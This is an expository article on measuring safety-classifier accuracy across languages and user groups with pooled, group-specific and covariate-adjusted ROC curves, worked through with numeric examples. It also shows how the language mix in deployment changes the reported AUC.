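# Covariate-adjusted ROC curves for safety classifiers: accuracy by user group and the effect of the deployment mix

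## Safety classifiers, ROC curves and user groups

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for how likely it is to be harmful. Social platforms run these classifiers on posts and comments. Chatbot companies run them on users' prompts and the chatbot's replies, where they are called guard models. Developers usually publish a classifier's accuracy as one number, the headline figure, but the classifier may work much worse for users who write in some languages or dialects than for others. Medical statisticians met the same problem with diagnostic tests, whose accuracy can vary with a patient's age or sex. Their main tools for it are variants of the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots how many true cases a test catches against how many false alarms it raises.

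A classifier's headline score can hide large differences between user groups. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a multilingual guard model that checks chatbot replies in 17 languages and has a headline F1 of 83.1. F1, given here out of 100, combines the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The guard scores 87.1 in English but 64.2 in Hindi. In English it misses 4.6% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 4.7% of benign ones; in Hindi it misses 22.2% and wrongly flags 12.8%. The test set has the same 1,709 conversations in every language, so differences in topic or in the amount of harmful content do not explain the lower Hindi score. Either the guard handles Hindi poorly or something went wrong in the Hindi versions of the texts.

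Lenin and colleagues print the figures for each language in an appendix. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) write in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that most published safety evaluations give only a single score per system, sometimes with a table for the largest languages. They also cite earlier work on dialect, in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets.

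### From a score to a flag

The route from text to score is easy to follow in the guard model that Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Shieldstral*. The model receives a text along with a yes/no question, such as whether the content promotes violence. It computes one number for the answer "yes" and one for the answer "no", z_yes and z_no, and turns the two into a score between 0 and 1:

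s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The system then flags every text that scores at or above a threshold and lets the rest through. Calvi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, so their system flags a text whenever "yes" is at least as likely as "no".

That choice is a convention, and other developers choose differently. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for prompts in Bangla that uses the same model at two thresholds, 0.43 for the experiments and 0.35 for deployments that need to catch more of the unsafe prompts. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's moderation service as returning a score and a yes/no flag for each of 13 categories of harm. OpenAI does not disclose the thresholds behind the flags.

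Some safety classifiers don't give a single score directly. The multilingual HaloGuard model assigns a probability of harm to each token (a word or piece of a word) as the chatbot's reply appears, and it fires when three tokens in a row all reach 0.675. The highest level that any three consecutive tokens all reach can serve as a single score for the reply, with 0.675 as an ordinary threshold. Other guard models return only a label. Of the eleven guards that Calvi and colleagues list, including their own, three give a score and eight give a label, with or without written reasons. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard that sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the operator can choose whether to flag the middle category. When Sabadin and colleagues ran the smallest version on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, it called 40 to 50% of them unsafe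 in ten languages. Counting "controversial" as a flag too raised the share to between 78 and 85%. If a guard officially gives only a label but its weights are public, a researcher can often still extract a probability, as Sabadin and colleagues did with PolyGuard.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Two rates describe what a threshold does. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags; the remainder are misses. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign texts that it flags. Suppose a classifier has scored ten messages, five of them harmful and five benign. The harmful ones scored 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30, and the benign ones 0.65, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. Three possible thresholds give these results:

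| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged (TPR) | Benign messages flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.30 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of TPR and FPR that one threshold produces. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent messages, and changing the threshold alone can't avoid this trade-off. The ROC curve plots all the operating points, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz, 2020) dates the curve to the Second World War, when it was used to assess how well radar operators could tell enemy aircraft from other objects, such as flocks of birds. A classifier whose scores carry no information gives the diagonal line, where TPR equals FPR. A perfect classifier's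 curve passes through the top left corner, where it catches all harm and flags no innocent messages.

The usual summary of the curve is the area under it (AUC), which runs from 0.5 for a useless classifier to 1 for a perfect one. The AUC is also the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random benign one, so it can be found by counting the pairs in which the harmful text scores higher, with ties counted as half. The five harmful and five benign messages make 25 pairs. The harmful messages at 0.75 and 0.70 each score above all five benign ones, which gives 10 correct pairs. Those at 0.60 and 0.55 each score above every benign message except the one at 0.65, which adds 8. The last harmful message, at 0.30, scores above three benign ones. The total is 21 correct pairs out of 25, an AUC of 0.84.

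The area and the count agree because of how the curve is drawn. As the threshold falls from a very high value, the curve rises by a fifth each time the threshold passes a harmful message and moves a fifth to the right each time it passes a benign one. Each benign message therefore adds a column to the area, a fifth wide and as tall as the share of harmful messages that scored above it. In the example, the heights are 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1. They sum to 4.2, and a fifth of that is 0.84.

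F1 is calculated at one threshold, and it changes with the share of harmful texts in the data even if the classifier and threshold stay the same. AUC depends on neither the threshold nor that share. But it is an average over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose, so a user cannot infer from a good AUC how often the deployed system will flag an innocent message.

### Two ways in which a group can differ

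A covariate is any known attribute of the text or its writer other than harmfulness, such as the language. Its values define the groups. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) distinguishes two effects a covariate can have on a test. We can illustrate both with the ten messages by assuming they are in language A. In language B, every message, harmful or benign, scores 0.20 higher than in A. In language C, benign messages score the same as in A, but harmful ones score 0.20 lower. The threshold is 0.50 for all three languages.

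| Language | Scores of harmful messages | Scores of benign messages | TPR | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | 80% | 20% | 0.84 |
| B | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.75, 0.50 | 0.85, 0.60, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 | 100% | 40% | 0.84 |
| C | 0.55, 0.50, 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | 40% | 20% | 0.62 |

The classifier raises twice as many false alarms for writers in language B as for writers in A, but it ranks messages equally well in both languages. The two languages have the same ROC curve, but the classifier operates at a different point on it for each. The shift in scores need not be constant. Janes and Pepe note that any change to the scores that preserves their order and applies equally to both classes leaves the curve unchanged. Their medical example is a study across several hospitals, where differences in equipment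 may raise or lower everyone's readings at one site without making the test better or worse there.

The classifier is worse at separating harmful from benign text in language C, where the scores overlap more and the ROC curve is lower. The false alarm rate is the same in A and C, so anyone who checked only that rate would call the classifier fair, but it misses three in five harmful texts in C, compared with one in five in A.

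What an operator can do about a gap depends on this distinction. For language B, a threshold of 0.70 gives exactly the same error rates as for A. No threshold does this for language C. Catching 80% of its harmful messages takes a threshold of 0.35, which also flags 40% of the benign ones, so only a better model would help. To use separate thresholds, the operator must know which group a message belongs to. Lenin and colleagues applied one decision rule to all their benchmarks because there is no way to know in deployment which benchmark a request resembles. They found that tuning the thresholds to each benchmark would have inflated the average F1 by about three points. Language is an easier case, since software can usually detect it from the text. A writer's dialect or background is harder to establish, and asking for it may be unwelcome.

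Real classifiers show both effects. Sabadin and colleagues tested an open toxicity classifier on sentences in eleven languages. Some sentences were implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs or profanity), and others were harmless but looked like hate, for instance because they quoted it to object to it. The classifier's typical score on the harmless sentences ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. Dutch and Hindi (in Latin script) come close to a pure shift in scores. Their AUCs are nearly equal, at 0.63 and 0.64, but at the common threshold of 0.5 the classifier flagged 39% of the harmless Dutch sentences and 58% of the harmless Hindi ones, and it missed 37% of the hateful Dutch sentences and 19% of the hateful Hindi ones. The match with language B is approximate, because curves with equal areas can have different shapes.

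The larger Qwen3Guard model is the clearer example of a change in separation. It flagged similar shares of the harmless sentences in English (26%) and Arabic (29%), but it missed 9% of the implicit hate in English and 63% in Arabic, and the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.59. Native speakers could usually classify the Arabic sentences correctly, with individuals averaging 86% accuracy over the two classes. The error rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because the tests are hard by design and Qwen3Guard's developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech. The difference between the languages is more informative, because the model did the same kind of task in each.

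The two effects often occur together. The toxicity classifier's scores shift greatly between French and Portuguese, and its AUC also differs, at 0.53 for French and 0.62 for Portuguese. An analyst cannot determine from error rates at a single threshold how much of a gap in those rates comes from each effect.

### The medical vocabulary

The literature on these curves speaks of patients and blood tests, but its terms carry over almost one for one:

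| In medical papers | In content moderation |
|---|---|
| Case, or diseased subject | Harmful text |
| Control, or nondiseased subject | Benign text |
| Marker, or test result | The classifier's score |
| Sensitivity, or true positive fraction | True positive rate |
| 1 − specificity, or false positive fraction | False positive rate |
| Prevalence | Share of texts that are harmful |
| Covariate, such as age or study site | Language, dialect or user group |
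| Gold standard, such as a biopsy | Human label |

The last row of the table is the weakest. Inácio and colleagues assume a gold standard that classifies every patient correctly. A biopsy can come close to that, but labels for harm do not. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors of an earlier version of their guard and attributed 19% to wrong benchmark labels and 18% to disagreement about policy, with some errors falling under both. Label quality can also vary by group. In the French part of the hate-speech test, native-speaking annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. ROC analysis treats the labels as correct, so a language with noisier labels will tend to look like language C even if the classifier handles it well.

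With that reservation, moderation can borrow three curves from medicine. The pooled ROC curve combines the texts of all groups and applies one threshold to everyone. The covariate-specific ROC curve describes a single group. The covariate-adjusted ROC curve (AROC), which Janes and Pepe proposed, averages the group curves at equal false positive rates, weighting each group by its share of the harmful texts. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) points out that the pooled curve is not an average of the group curves. *ROCnReg* (2020), a paper on software for these methods, warns that the pooled curve can mislead whenever a covariate affects the scores, even if every group has the same curve, as languages A and B do.

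## Three ROC curves: pooled, group-specific and covariate-adjusted

The definitions are easier to follow with whole distributions of scores than with ten messages. Suppose a classifier scores texts in two languages, again A and B, and the benign and harmful scores in each language follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with a standard deviation of 1. In A, benign scores have mean 0 and harmful scores have mean 2, written N(0,1) and N(2,1). In B, both means are one point higher, giving N(1,1) and N(3,1). A score between 0 and 1 cannot be exactly normal, but the difference between z_yes and z_no in the guard model of Calvi and colleagues can take any value, and it has the same ROC curve as the final score.

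Language B is a pure shift, as it was with the ten messages. The AUC is 0.921 in both languages, but their error rates at a common threshold differ widely:

| Thresholds | FPR in A | TPR in A | FPR in B | TPR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 for both languages | 5% | 64% | 26% | 91% |
| 1.645 for A, 2.645 for B | 5% | 64% | 5% | 64% |

### The group curves and the pooled curve

Janes and Pepe gave formal definitions of the three curves in their 2006 working paper; the journal version is *Adjusting for covariate effects on classification accuracy* (2009). Write FPR_g(c) and TPR_g(c) for the shares of benign and harmful texts in group g that score at or above a threshold c. For any false positive rate t, let c_g(t) be the threshold that gives group g exactly that rate. The covariate-specific ROC curve of group g is then

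ROC_g(t) = TPR_g(c_g(t))

At a false positive rate of 5%, both languages have a TPR of 64%, and they agree at every other rate too. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, both have the curve

ROC(t) = Φ(2 + Φ⁻¹(t))

where 2 is the distance between the harmful and benign means. The AUC follows from the same distance. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one is itself normal, with mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.921.

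For the pooled curve there is a single threshold c. Let v_g be group g's share of all benign texts and w_g its share of all harmful texts. Then

pooled FPR(c) = Σ v_g × FPR_g(c)

pooled TPR(c) = Σ w_g × TPR_g(c)

Both rates are averages over the groups, but the pooled curve is not an average of the group curves, because a common threshold puts each group at a different point on its own curve. Suppose each language supplies half of the benign texts and half of the harmful ones. A pooled FPR of 5% then requires a threshold of about 2.34. There, the classifier flags 1% of benign texts in A and 9% in B, an average of 5%, and catches 37% of harmful texts in A and 75% in B, an average of 56%. In each language separately, it can catch 64% at an FPR of 5%, so at that rate the pooled curve is eight points below the curve that both groups share.

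The pooled point (5%, 56%) falls below the common curve because it is the midpoint of the straight line between two points on that curve, (1%, 37%) and (9%, 75%). The curve is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises, so a straight line between any two of its points runs beneath it. Balancing the test set does not prevent this, since the languages in this example are already balanced. Janes and Pepe likewise note that medical studies that match each patient with healthy people of the same age must still adjust for age in the analysis, or the ROC curve will be too low. A benchmark with the same translated conversations in every language has this matched design.

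*Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* states more broadly that the pooled curve lies below the adjusted one whenever the group curves are concave and the harmful and benign texts have the same mix of groups. The argument about straight lines supports this rule only for groups that share a curve, and the rule can fail otherwise. For example, a classifier might separate the classes perfectly in one of two equally common languages and do no better than chance in the other. A common threshold might flag every harmful text and no benign ones in the first language, and 10% of both classes in the second, giving a pooled FPR of 5% and a pooled TPR of 55%. If each language had an FPR of 5%, the TPRs would be 100% and 5%, so the adjusted TPR, which is their average, would be only 52.5%.

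If most harmful texts are in B and most benign ones in A, the pooled curve can also lie above a curve that both groups share. B's higher scores then help to rank harmful texts above benign ones, even though those scores are higher because of the language, not the content. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) notes more generally that rescaling the scores separately in each group can change the pooled order even if it preserves the order within every group.

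If benign scores have the same distribution in every group, one threshold gives all groups the same FPR, and Janes and Pepe point out that the pooled and adjusted curves coincide. An analyst can therefore start by comparing benign scores across languages, which requires no harmful texts.

### Three ways to read the adjusted curve

In symbols, the weighted average that defines the covariate-adjusted ROC curve (AROC) is

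AROC(t) = Σ w_g × ROC_g(t)

For a continuous covariate, such as a user's age, an integral replaces the sum. Languages A and B have the same curve, so the AROC equals that curve whatever the weights. Its value at a 5% false positive rate is 64%.

The weights matter when separation differs between languages. If a language C has benign scores of N(0,1), as in A, but harmful scores of N(1.5,1), its AUC is 0.856 and its TPR at a false positive rate of 5% is 44%. If A and C each supply half of the harmful texts, the AROC at 5% is 54%. It rises to 59% if three quarters of the harmful texts are in A, and falls to 49% if three quarters are in C. The adjusted curve therefore depends on the harmful mix, even though the classifier is the same. It does not depend on the benign mix, so a developer can collect extra benign texts in a rare language to make the estimate more precise without changing the curve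 being estimated.

The AROC can also be read as the performance of a decision rule that gives each group its own threshold, c_g(t), so that every group has a false positive rate (FPR) of t. The overall FPR is then also t, and the overall true positive rate (TPR) is AROC(t). In the example, thresholds of 1.645 for A and 2.645 for B give an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 64%. Janes and Pepe consider this interpretation an advantage of the AROC, because many other possible averages do not correspond to any set of classification rules. However, the rule equalises only the false positive rates. When A and C both have an FPR of 5%, the system misses 36% of harmful texts in A and 56% in C.

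The remaining interpretation of AROC(t) uses placement values. The placement value of a harmful text is the share of benign texts from the same group that score above it. A harmful text that scores 2.645 has a placement value of 0.4% in language A but 5% in B. If every group's FPR is held at t, the system flags a harmful text exactly when its placement value is at most t. AROC(t) is therefore the share of harmful texts with a placement value of at most t, which is the cumulative distribution of the placement values at t. Comparing each harmful text with the benign texts of all groups together would give the pooled curve instead.

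To draw the covariate-adjusted ROC curve (AROC), we convert each text's score into its percentile among benign texts in the same language, pool the percentiles and plot an ordinary ROC curve from them. Doctors use the same kind of standardisation when they express a child's weight as a percentile among children of the same height and sex.

The area under the AROC, the adjusted AUC (AAUC), is the average of the group AUCs, weighted by each group's share of the harmful texts. Equivalently, it is 1 minus the mean placement value, or the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random benign text from the same group. The AAUC is 0.921 for groups A and B, and about 0.89 when the harmful texts are split evenly between A and C.

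Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, have reservations about the AAUC as a guide to practice. Doctors never have to decide which of two patients is sick, and the AAUC, like any AUC, includes thresholds that nobody would use. They prefer the TPR at one chosen FPR, which is the share of cases a usable rule would catch. A partial area, covering only false positive rates up to some limit, is a compromise, but it has no direct practical meaning.

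### Estimating the adjusted curve by hand

Janes and colleagues estimate the AROC from placement values in two steps. An analyst first estimates the distribution of benign scores in each group and uses it to calculate a placement value for every harmful text. The distribution of those placement values is then the estimated AROC.

Suppose a small test set has five benign texts in each language. The benign scores in A are −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.3, and those in B are −0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2. There are four harmful texts in A and two in B:

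| Language | Harmful text's score | Benign texts above it, same language | Placement value | Benign texts above it, both languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| A | 1.7 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 1 of 10 |
| A | 1.1 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 3 of 10 |
| A | 0.3 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 6 of 10 |
| B | 3.1 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| B | 1.9 | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 1 of 10 |

Three of the six placement values are 0, so the AROC starts at 50%. Five are at most 0.2, so the AROC is 83% at a false positive rate of 20%. All six are at most 0.4, so it reaches 100% at a false positive rate of 40%. The mean placement value is 0.8/6 = 0.133, so the AAUC is 1 − 0.133 = 0.867. The weighted average of the group AUCs is also 0.867, with 0.85 in A weighted by four sixths and 0.90 in B by two sixths.

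The last column gives the pooled curve. Only four of the six harmful texts have at most 20% of all benign texts scoring above them, so the pooled TPR at a 20% false positive rate is 67%. The pooled AUC is 0.817. The harmful text that scored 0.3 in language A accounts for much of the gap. Two of the five benign texts in A score above it, compared with four of the five in B, where scores are generally higher.

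When a harmful and a benign text have the same score, a threshold at that score flags both. The benign text therefore counts in full against the harmful one on the ROC curve, but as half when calculating the area under the curve. This difference can matter for guard models that round their scores or return only a few levels.

With five benign texts per language, placement values can move only in steps of 20%. To resolve a false positive rate of 1% by counting, an analyst needs at least a hundred benign texts in every group, and far more to estimate it reliably. Modelling the benign scores makes better use of scarce data. Janes and colleagues offer a linear model in which a covariate shifts all benign scores equally, without changing the shape of their distribution around the mean. Each harmful text can then be compared with the residuals (scores minus the mean for their group) of benign texts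 from every language, which in this example gives ten comparisons instead of five. If the assumption of a common shape is wrong and benign scores in one language have a longer upper tail than in the others, the model will set that language's threshold too low and its true false positive rate will be higher than intended.

The model covers only the benign scores, and the harmful scores need no assumed distribution. Janes and colleagues measure uncertainty with the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times and recalculates the curve each time. The redrawing should mimic how the data were collected. For example, if the test set contains several messages from one user, the bootstrap should draw all of that user's messages together instead of drawing messages individually.

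### Regression methods and tests for a difference between groups

Counting within groups works when the groups are a few languages. It fails for a continuous covariate, such as message length, or for combinations of language, dialect and age that leave only a few texts in each group. Regression methods handle these cases by assuming that accuracy changes smoothly with the covariates or follows a simple formula.

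One approach is to model the scores of both classes and derive the group curve from the two models. If benign scores at a covariate value x have mean μ₀(x) and standard deviation σ₀(x), harmful scores have μ₁(x) and σ₁(x), and both are normal, the curve is

ROC(t | x) = Φ(a(x) + b(x) × Φ⁻¹(t)), with a(x) = (μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)) / σ₁(x) and b(x) = σ₀(x) / σ₁(x)

Languages A and B both have a = 2 and b = 1, so the formula reduces to the earlier one. In *ROC Analysis with Covariate Adjustment Using Neural Network Models*, Hammouri, Zou and colleagues (2025) train neural networks to estimate the means and then the variances, which allows the covariates to have complicated effects, but they still assume normal scores. They call the resulting curve "covariate-adjusted", but Janes and Pepe would call it covariate-specific because it describes people with one particular set of characteristics.

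Another approach models the curve directly. Janes and colleagues first calculate placement values and then fit

ROC(t | Z) = Φ(α₀ + α₁Φ⁻¹(t) + α₂Z + α₃Z × Φ⁻¹(t))

where Z is the covariate, for instance 0 for language A and 1 for language B. A nonzero α₂ means that separation differs between the groups, and a nonzero α₃ means that the difference varies with the false positive rate. In the running example α₀ is 2, α₁ is 1 and the other two are 0. With C in place of B, α₂ would be −0.5.

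This regression can also test whether the curve varies with the covariate, by checking whether the confidence interval for α₂ includes zero. Janes and colleagues applied a version without the α₃ term to a hearing test for infants, with age in months as the covariate. The estimate was 0.045 per month, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.100, so the effect of age was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence for a common curve, because only 149 of the 5,056 tested ears were impaired and the estimated effect over 20 months adds up to 0.9, on a scale where the harmful and benign texts of language A are 2 apart. A safety team with a few dozen harmful texts in a language could easily get a nonsignificant result for a gap that matters, so it should look at how large a difference the interval allows. Other tests compare curves without assuming a formula for their shape.

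Bayesian versions put fewer restrictions on the distribution of benign scores. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* models it as a mixture of normal distributions whose means can vary smoothly with the covariates. The mixture can have two peaks or a long tail without the analyst knowing this in advance. Each run of the fitting procedure yields a set of placement values for the harmful texts, and a further step weights those texts randomly to reflect sampling uncertainty. This produces one possible AROC per run. The average over thousands of runs is the estimate, and the spread gives the margin of error. Bayesian versions need more computing time, and Hammouri and colleagues report that the Bayesian alternative was impractical on their data, even with several hours on the available hardware.

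*ROCnReg*, a free package for the statistical language R, implements most of these methods. It estimates all three curves by counting, regression or Bayesian methods. It can also calculate the group thresholds for a target FPR, which an operator would need to apply the AROC's decision rule. *The Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Inácio and Rodríguez-Álvarez, 2022) reviews the estimation methods and adds a new Bayesian one.

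### Which curve to report

Where separation differs between groups, Janes and Pepe recommend the covariate-specific curves, with the AROC as a summary. For A and C, the AROC at 5% might be 54%, which is not accurate for either language. This average may still be useful for comparing two classifiers, or when some groups are too small for their own curves, but it does not replace the group figures.

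If all the groups have the same ROC curve, the AROC equals that curve, and estimating it from all the harmful texts at once is more precise than estimating it separately in each language.

The case against the pooled curve is less clear when a system applies one threshold to everyone. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* calls the pooled result biased relative to the test's "true potential", meaning what it could do with a suitable threshold in each group, but users experience the thresholds actually in use. If an operator runs the classifier at a threshold of 1.645 in both languages and reports an AROC of 64% at a 5% false positive rate, the report is correct about the classifier's potential but badly misleading for writers in B, where the system flags 26% of innocent texts. With a common threshold, the developer should also publish each group's TPR and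 FPR at that threshold. The pooled point gives the overall error rates if the test data have the same mix as the traffic.

### Equal false alarms or equal misses

The AROC averages group curves vertically, comparing TPRs at the same FPR. Janes and Pepe mention the alternative of averaging horizontally. Each group then gets a threshold d_g(r) that catches the same share r of its harmful texts, and the false positive rates are averaged with the benign mix as weights:

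adjusted FPR(r) = Σ v_g × FPR_g(d_g(r))

The two methods give the same curve if separation is the same in all groups. For A and B, thresholds of 0.72 and 1.72 both catch 90% of harmful texts and flag 24% of benign ones, and that point lies on their common curve. For A and C the methods differ. Suppose each of these two languages supplies half of the harmful and half of the benign texts:

| Rule | FPR in A | FPR in C | Harmful texts missed in A | Harmful texts missed in C |
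|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 90% in each language | 24% | 41% | 10% | 10% |
| Same FPR in each language | 32% | 32% | 6% | 15% |

The two rules have the same overall false positive rate and almost the same overall number of misses, but they distribute the errors differently between groups. When the groups have equal false positive rates, harmful texts in C get through more than twice as often as those in A. Equalizing detection rates removes that difference, but innocent writers in C then face far more false alarms.

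Li, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Covariate adjustment in continuous biomarker assessment*, develop the version with equal TPRs for cancer screening. They argue that missing an aggressive cancer usually does much more harm than a false alarm, because a biopsy follows every positive result and can correct the error. Similar reasoning applies to a safety team that must keep misses below a fixed limit in every language, for example for instructions on building weapons, if a flag only sends the prompt to a slower and more accurate check. Equal TPRs also matter if attackers can choose the language, since they could pick one in which the classifier misses more. If a flag immediately blocks a message or suspends an account, no second check can correct the error, and equal false positive rates are easier to defend.

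Setting thresholds for equal TPRs requires harmful texts, which may be scarce in a small language, whereas thresholds for equal FPRs require benign texts, which are usually plentiful. Li and colleagues reduce the amount of harmful data needed by modelling only the part of the harmful distribution that matters for the chosen TPR. When the covariate only divides texts into groups, their model adds no assumptions and reduces to counting within each group. Li's *Continuous Biomarker Evaluation with Adjustment of Covariates* provides the accompanying R software, which calculates thresholds for equal TPRs or equal FPRs.

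### Adjusting for language or adding it to the classifier

Adjusting the ROC curve for language is different from adding language to the classifier as an input. A model that takes both the original score and the language can estimate the probability that a text is harmful, but that probability also reflects how common harmful texts are in each language. Janes and Pepe warn that the ROC curve of such a combined score does not measure how well the original score works within a group.

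Their illustration has a weak marker and a strong covariate, both normally distributed. Cases exceed controls by 0.5 standard deviations on the marker and by 1.5 on the covariate, and the two measurements are nearly uncorrelated. These figures imply an AUC of 0.86 for the best combination of the two, with almost all of that accuracy coming from the covariate. Among people with the same covariate value, they imply an AUC of only 0.60 for the marker.

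In moderation, such a combination also changes who gets flagged. Suppose that, in the earlier example, 10% of texts in language A and 30% in language B are harmful. An operator combines score and language into a probability of harm and flags every text above a common probability, chosen so that the FPR in A is 5%. That cut-off is about 29%, which corresponds to an original score of 1.645 in A and 1.97 in B. The system then flags 17% of innocent texts in B, because the higher rate of harm in B raises the estimated probability for every text in that language, whatever its content. Covariate adjustment would set the threshold for B at 2.645 and flag 5% of innocent texts there.

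If the operator only wants to separate harmful from benign texts across all traffic, the combined score makes fewer errors overall. Janes and colleagues use it for a separate purpose, which is to measure how much accuracy a marker adds to the covariates. They do this by comparing the combined ROC curve with the curve for the covariates alone. Within-language percentiles, by contrast, correct only for the level and spread of benign scores, so a high rate of harmful texts in a language does not raise the percentile of a benign text written in it.

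## How the deployment mix changes the reported figure

Moving a classifier to another platform changes the mix of languages and the amount of harmful text in each, but not the model. The measured AUC can then rise or fall even if the classifier separates harmful from benign text as well as before in every language. For example, suppose benign texts score N(0,1) in language A and N(1,1) in language B, while harmful texts score N(2,1) in A and N(3,1) in B. The AUC within each language is 0.921, whatever the mix.

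### The pooled AUC as an average over pairs of groups

The pooled AUC compares harmful and benign texts whatever language each is in. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, define a cross-group AUC, which they call xAUC, as the chance that a harmful text from group g scores above a benign text from group h. If w_g is again group g's share of the harmful texts and v_h is group h's share of the benign ones, then

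pooled AUC = Σ_g Σ_h w_g × v_h × AUC(g, h)

The proof only requires sorting the harmful-benign pairs by group. A share w_g × v_h of all pairs combines a harmful text from group g with a benign text from group h, and the harmful text receives the higher score in a fraction AUC(g, h) of them. When g and h are the same, AUC(g, h) is the ordinary AUC within that group.

With two languages there are four kinds of pair. Harmful texts in A have a mean only one point above benign texts in B, so the cross-group AUC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.760. Harmful texts in B have a mean three points above benign texts in A, which gives Φ(3/√2) = 0.983. The mix determines how much each kind of pair counts:

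| Harmful text from | Benign text from | AUC | Both mixes even | B has 80% of harmful, 20% of benign | B has 20% of harmful, 80% of benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.921 | 25% | 16% | 16% |
| B | B | 0.921 | 25% | 16% | 16% |
| B | A | 0.983 | 25% | 64% | 4% |
| A | B | 0.760 | 25% | 4% | 64% |
| **Pooled AUC** | | | **0.90** | **0.95** | **0.82** |

The gain in the 0.95 case comes from the language, which itself predicts harm in that mix. Consider a scorer that uses only the language, giving every text in B a 1 and every text in A a 0. Within either language its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. But when B has 80% of the harmful texts and 20% of the benign ones, it ranks 64% of pairs correctly and ties on another 32%, for a pooled AUC of 0.80. In the opposite mix its pooled AUC is 0.20. The real classifier also gives higher scores to texts in B, so some of the same effect raises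 its pooled AUC in the first mix and lowers it in the second.

The share of cross-group pairs rises quickly with the number of groups. In a test set where 17 languages each contribute the same number of harmful texts and the same number of benign texts, only one harmful-benign pair in 17 comes from a single language, so 94% of the pairs behind the pooled AUC compare texts in different languages. Even with two groups, the pooled AUC can be high while the classifier fails in one of them. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) gives a toy example with six items in two groups, where the pooled AUC is 0.89 and the AUC in one group is 0.5.

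Kallus and Zhou found large cross-group differences in data on criminal defendants from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. They trained a model that gives high scores to people unlikely to reoffend. Its AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, which suggests it works slightly better for Black defendants. But it had only a 60% chance of ranking a Black defendant who did not reoffend above a white defendant who committed a violent offence. With the races swapped, the chance was 81%. Their other averages imply a pooled AUC of about 0.73, so a reader could not detect this difference from the pooled figure or the two within-group figures.

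A change in mix can make even a perfect classifier appear barely better than chance. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study AI systems whose outputs must meet two requirements, with a checker that scores only one of them. They measure the checker's AUC at ranking outputs that meet both requirements above all others. A perfect checker ranks these successes above every output that fails its own requirement, but it gives the same score to successes and outputs that fail only the other requirement. If outputs that fail only the other requirement make up a share q of all failures, the perfect checker's AUC is 1 − q/2. As one system learned during training to meet the checker's requirement, q rose from about 33% to 97%, and a perfect checker's AUC fell from 0.833 to 0.515.

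Cieślak and Łubiński prove that when q is that high, an AUC near 0.5 is compatible with any accuracy on the checker's own requirement, even if q is known. An outsider could recover the two components from two AUCs measured at different known values of q, provided the scores within each kind of failure stay the same. Languages A and B have four component AUCs, so an outsider would need pooled figures from four suitably different mixes. It would be much easier for the developer to publish the components.

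### From traffic shares and harm rates to weights

An operator usually thinks in terms of traffic, not of separate harmful and benign mixes. Let q_g now be group g's share of all traffic, π_g the share of its texts that are harmful, and p the harmful share overall. The weights follow:

w_g = q_g × π_g / p

v_g = q_g × (1 − π_g) / (1 − p)

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* points out that the two sets of weights are linked because the same traffic shares appear in both.

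Suppose that 80% of traffic is in language A and 20% in language B, with harm rates of 0.1% and 1.6%. Out of 100,000 messages, 80,000 are in A, of which 80 are harmful, and 20,000 are in B, of which 320 are harmful. B therefore has 80% of the harmful messages and 19.8% of the benign ones (19,680 of 99,600). This is the 0.95 case, and swapping the two languages' traffic shares and harm rates gives the 0.82 case.

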